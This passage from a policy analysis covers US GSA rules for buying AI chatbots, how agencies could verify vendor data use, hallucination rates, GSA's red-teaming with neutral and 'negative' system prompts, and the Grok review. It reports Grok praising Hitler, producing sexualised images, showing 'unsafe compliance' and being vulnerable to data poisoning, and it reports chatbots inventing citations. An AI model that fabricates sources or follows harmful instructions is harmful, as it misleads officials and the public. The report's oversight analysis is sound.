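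She suggested borrowing from the rules on conflicts of interest in procurement. If the same people or systems handled both the government's data and general product development, an agency could infer misuse. The vendor could rebut the inference by producing dated product plans or showing that it kept the teams apart. This would put the burden of proof on the vendor, which holds the evidence, although small vendors might struggle to staff separate teams.

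### Verdicts on the clause

The final text pleased most of the commenters who spoke publicly, according to *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called it a "significant improvement" and a stronger basis for protecting government data. Tillipman was "obviously thrilled" with the definition of usage context, though she said much work remained.

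Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought the government was "moving in the right direction" but found some of the language alarming. She objected to GSA's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase she thought officials could stretch to exclude vendors they disliked. Anex-Ries had a similar worry about political pressure, but neither criticism was about retention or training.

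Industry was less enthusiastic. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, which represents technology companies, saw "many improvements" but said parts of the clause could still keep companies out of the government market. Palantir and Nvidia did not respond to FedScoop's requests for comment, and Microsoft declined to comment. Companies have a fair point about cost, because separate storage and special access controls are expensive and will probably leave agencies with higher prices or fewer products to choose from.

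### How an agency could check

An agency cannot tell from a finished model whether a memo was used to train it. It has to rely largely on the vendor's documentation, its subcontractors' attestations and its certificate of deletion. The agency has grounds for a claim if these documents turn out to be false, but the vendor or its suppliers write all of them.

Tillipman pointed out that under the June draft, the government could request existing documentation, but GSA did not require vendors to record how they had classified a log or which records they had left out. A vendor might already have used or deleted the material by the time an agency asked. The new definition gives agencies and vendors a better rule for classifying records, but it helps an agency only if the vendor keeps evidence of how it applied the rule.

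Access logs would be more useful, because an agency could compare them with its own support requests and ask about any access that did not match. The March draft required vendors to log and justify every instance of a person viewing government data, and to show the government those logs. Independent FedRAMP assessors can test the underlying access controls, but those tests do not show what an authorised employee did with the data.

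Agencies could also test directly whether vendors train on their prompts, by placing invented, distinctive sentences in harmless prompts and later checking whether new models complete them. GSA has reserved a right to run automated assessments of the models, which might cover such a test. A match would be strong evidence of a breach, but finding none would prove little, because models do not memorise all their training data. The test also would not detect a vendor that stored or studied the prompts without training on them.

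## Wrong answers, model testing and staff cuts

Even an agency with full control over its data can act on a chatbot's false answer. Hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact, are worded as confidently as correct answers, so readers can seldom detect them from the wording alone. A model that lacks a fact can indicate this or guess, and some models guess far more often than others.

### How often models guess

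The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. It calculates how often a model gave a false answer, instead of declining, on the questions it didn't answer correctly. The firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026).

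At those rates, if each model failed to answer 400 questions correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra would give 236 false answers and decline 164 times, while Gemini 4 Carbon would give 44 and decline 356 times. In practice, models miss different numbers of questions. A model that missed 100 and guessed on 59% of them would give 59 false answers, while one that missed 600 and guessed on 11% would give 66.

The rates also do not measure how often federal employees get false answers. Much office work is summarising or rewriting a document the employee supplies, which probably leaves the model less to guess. Agencies also often use other models. They received OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models in August 2026, three months before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, and Gemini 4 Carbon was open only to selected users when Artificial Analysis tested it. In February 2026 USAi offered models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, according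 to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026).

### Three federal cases

The best-documented errors are in the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, which a presidential commission published in May 2025. The news site NOTUS looked up the report's citations, which nobody had checked before publication, and found seven sources that did not appear to exist. The Washington Post then found "oaicite", a tag that ChatGPT can leave in its output, in some of the references. The tag is strong evidence that someone used ChatGPT on the references, though it does not identify the person or the version of ChatGPT. The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues", and the administration issued a corrected report.

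The evidence is weaker for Elsa, an assistant that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave its staff in June 2025. In July, three employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones. One said that anything they had no time to double-check was unreliable. The FDA's commissioner replied that he had not heard those concerns and that using Elsa was optional, but the agency's head of AI acknowledged that it could hallucinate. The employees were anonymous, and CNN did not report that a false citation had changed a drug decision.

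In January 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) warned about two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which the department's health service had authorised clinicians to use with patient information. The inspector general found that the health service had no formal mechanism for identifying, tracking and resolving the risks, and that those in charge had not coordinated with its patient safety centre. The inspector general did not tie these findings to harm to a particular patient, but without such a mechanism the health service could easily miss a pattern of errors.

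The first two cases predate the OneGov chatbot deals, so they are not evidence that those deals caused errors. They show how errors can get through when a busy office treats a draft as finished work.

### The employee as the safeguard

GSA relies mainly on its employees to catch such errors. Its June 2026 privacy assessment of USAi lists hallucination as a risk and says answers are "not independently verified unless validated by the business process using the output". GSA tells users to review answers before official use, trains them in the limits of AI and gives them a way to report inaccuracies. It apparently also meant to bar staff from relying on unreviewed answers for official decisions, but the sentence in the assessment lacks a verb, so it is unclear how strict the rule is.

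Employees can review a chatbot's output effectively when they already know the subject. A summary of a long file is harder to review because the only sure way to check it is to read the file, which the employee hoped to avoid.

GSA's plans for AI have also become more ambitious. When it launched its in-house chatbot in March 2025, an official said that the tool was not meant for official agency decisions and that GSA would judge it by adoption, not by hours or workers saved, according to FedScoop's *GSA debuts new generative AI tool for workers*. Six months later, *AI strategies and compliance plan*, by the agency's chief AI officer (Whitman, 2025), listed uses that GSA had adopted or planned, including drafting acquisition strategies and "co-pilots" that look up regulations and generate recommendations for contracting officers. Contracting officers would still sign off, but possibly on recommendations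 written by a model.

GSA has stricter rules for what it calls high-impact uses, such as matching faces to verify identity. Staff proposing one must submit an impact statement, an independent evaluation plan and results from real-world tests, and a board of senior executives must approve the use. Ordinary drafting and summarising, which would probably include preparing a reference list for a health report, do not go through this process.

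### How GSA tests models

By August 2025 GSA had set up an AI safety team and a method for "red-teaming", or deliberately attacking a model to find its faults. Whitman described the method in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate* (2025). Testers first question the model without a system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a chatbot before any user types. They then add a normal system prompt, and finally a "negative" one. Comparing the three sets of answers should show how much a model's good behaviour depends on its instructions.

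The results go to a safety board, which approves whole families of models. This avoids a full review of every new version, but versions in one family can differ. In the October results from Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Carbon had a false answer rate of 11%, compared with 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, a model in the same family. Both rates are low, but a reviewer who had tested only Argon would have underestimated Carbon's.

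It is also unclear how much of GSA's testing checks for factual accuracy. A guide in the agency's public code repository mentions testing for misinformation, but GSA's spokespeople did not answer when FedScoop asked whether the agency was testing its own chatbot for it. Whitman talked mostly about performance, resistance to attack and harmful content, and a model could pass tests of all three and still invent a citation.

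Agencies can use the USAi console to ask several models the same questions and compare their answers. GSA has also announced a partnership with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center is to supply testing tools, advise on choosing and interpreting benchmarks, and help GSA test models in real federal work. The two plan to write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. Testing on real work would answer the main objection to general benchmarks, but the announcement included no results.

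### The Grok evaluation

Grok was the hardest case for this system. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X, after its system prompt had apparently gained an instruction not to "shy away" from certain claims. GSA's safety team tested Grok 3 and Grok 4, tried to reproduce the behaviour and looked for its cause. It sent the results to the office of the chief data officer, a post Whitman also held, which decided that Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines. A GSA official gave this account of the review in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* (2025), when the agency announced the 42-cent offer. USAi did not list Grok at the time.

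Criticism grew in early 2026, after Grok produced sexualised images of women and children. In *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, J.B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen argued that agencies had to suspend Grok until a full review was complete. He cited White House guidance that directs agencies to stop using an AI system when new evidence reveals risks they cannot adequately reduce, and noted that more than thirty organisations had warned the White House months earlier. He responded to the objection that every model has flaws by arguing that faults in other systems do not excuse one that has crossed a clear line. The images are good evidence of weak controls at xAI, but little evidence of how often Grok would misstate a regulation, which is the more likely problem in an office.

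GSA's own AI team also criticized Grok in an internal report circulated to top agency officials, which The Wall Street Journal described in February 2026. The team wrote that Grok's safety failures went beyond rare cases and "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that Grok was too ready to follow instructions when it ran without added safeguards. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that safety concerns were the main reason Grok was still not on USAi. GSA officials had still been told to put xAI's logo on the platform, so the site displayed the logo without offering the model.

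Josh Gruenbaum, the GSA commissioner in charge of purchasing, replied that the agency rigorously evaluates all frontier models, including xAI's. He said GSA had followed its usual process with xAI and was still determined to "keep it on schedule", presumably meaning the catalogue from which agencies buy. If so, he was defending the decision to sell Grok and did not explain why it was missing from GSA's own platform.

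The clearance and the later criticism may both be sound. Grok 4 could have met the guidelines with a careful system prompt and done badly without one, or the internal report may have covered newer versions. If the system prompt made the difference, an agency that buys Grok would need someone who can configure it safely. The newspaper's sources also said that recent tests had found Grok more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the material a model learns from. GSA has not published the report, so outsiders cannot check the method or compare Grok's scores with other models' scores.

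Grok has since become more prominent. On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a public chatbot run by GSA that answers questions using about 29,000 government websites. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that the chatbot uses both Gemini and Grok. Agencies can still buy Grok under the 2025 offer. It is unclear whether USAi has added Grok since February.

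The launch also showed how quickly an official chatbot's behaviour can change. When asked about the 2020 election, America.gov at first replied that official sources showed no fraud widespread enough to change the outcome, contradicting President Trump. While he was still speaking at the launch, the site began refusing "political questions", according to the Associated Press. The first answer was accurate, but somebody had apparently changed the chatbot's instructions or filters within hours, so test results from that morning would not have reflected its new behaviour.

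### Accuracy terms in the GSA AI clause

The GSA AI clause covers answers as well as data. Will reported that it requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to make a model put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This is relevant to the guessing that Artificial Analysis measures, since a model that acknowledges uncertainty guesses less. But the clause sets no maximum error rate, and a vendor whose model often guesses could still show that it had made an effort.

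Under the clause, the government may run automated assessments of a model for truthfulness, bias and safety, and may suspend its use at any time. In the June draft, a suspension would have lasted only until the vendor satisfactorily resolved the performance problem.

Vendors must also give notice within seven calendar days of a material change that weakens a model's guardrails, increases its bias or makes its answers less truthful. This partly fills the gap left by FedRAMP, which allows vendors to add a new model to an already authorised service. However, a vendor can report a drop in truthfulness only if it has measured truthfulness, and it will usually be the first to judge whether the drop is material. An agency could also use a worse model for several days before it is told.

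The notice is more useful if the agency also runs its own tests. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) points out that GSA combined notice of model changes with access to the successor model and tests run by the buyer, and recommends that private companies do the same. An agency could keep fifty questions from its daily work, with answers checked by its specialists, and run them on each new model before switching. This requires staff to write the questions and read the results.

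### The staff cuts

In the months before the OneGov chatbot deals, the government lost many of the people who might do that work. GSA eliminated 18F, a team that helped agencies build technology and buy software sensibly, and shrank 18F's parent unit, the Technology Transformation Services. FedScoop noted that the in-house chatbot arrived just after these cuts, amid worries that the administration would use AI to replace the people it had laid off. The other figures below come from press reports, including a ProPublica investigation of FedRAMP published in March 2026.

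| Office | Role in checking AI | Reported cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Technology Transformation Services (GSA) | Advised agencies on technology and helped build GSA's chatbot | Lost 18F, about 90 people, on 1 March 2025; its director told staff to expect a unit about half its former size |
| FedRAMP (GSA) | Reviews the security of cloud services | About two dozen employees and a $10 million budget, the lowest in a decade, by March 2026 |
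| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Defends civilian networks and advises agencies on security | From about 3,400 employees in January 2025 to about 2,400 that December |

The cuts at CISA directly affect GSA's plans. In September 2025 Whitman wrote that GSA was preparing joint evaluations with CISA's red-teaming programme, so that agencies using USAi could use government-wide safety tests. By the end of the year CISA had lost nearly a third of its staff.

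### Failed checks and the effect of fewer staff

The record only partly supports a link between the errors and the staff cuts. Some checks on services other than chatbots failed while the offices were still well staffed. In March 2023 GSA's inspector general found that the agency had misled customers by claiming that Login.gov, its sign-in service, met a federal identity standard when it did not. ProPublica found that in December 2024, before the cuts, FedRAMP authorised a Microsoft cloud service although its reviewers had complained for years that they could not properly assess the service's security.

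The congressional watchdog GAO has found pressure on staff but has not shown that this pressure led to wrong answers. In July 2025 it reported that generative AI uses at selected agencies had risen from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, and that officials struggled to get enough technical resources and keep their policies up to date. In January 2026 it found that four agencies, including GSA, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. This makes agencies more likely to repeat each other's mistakes.

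The claim that fewer staff means weaker checks is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. FedRAMP has been authorising services at a record pace with a much smaller team, so each reviewer has either less time per service or better tools. Figures on review hours or on faults found after approval would help show which, but FedRAMP's count of authorisations measures only speed. The Grok case is evidence against the claim, because GSA's reduced workforce still found serious problems and reported them to senior officials. Critics of that case dispute the decision to go on selling Grok, which more testers would not necessarily have changed.

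The administration hopes that AI will ease the shortage. The federal chief information officer has said it could mitigate staffing losses, according to a Nextgov headline linked from *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, 2026). GSA is counting on automation and shared testing. FedRAMP 20x automates part of the security review, and one central team can test a model once for many agencies. Ryan Palmer of GSA said in October that the agency handles "most of the boring work", including testing, so that agencies "can just rapidly turn the key", as Bracken reported, but he did not mention the cuts. Whitman's 2025 plan also included a promise to hire more data scientists, security specialists and evaluation experts.

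Sharing testing across agencies makes sense for anything that is the same everywhere, such as a model's resistance to attack or its tendency to guess. Shared tests cannot show whether a particular summary left out the one paragraph that mattered to a veteran's claim. GSA's privacy assessment leaves that check to the office using the answer, so an agency using a chatbot still needs staff who know the case.
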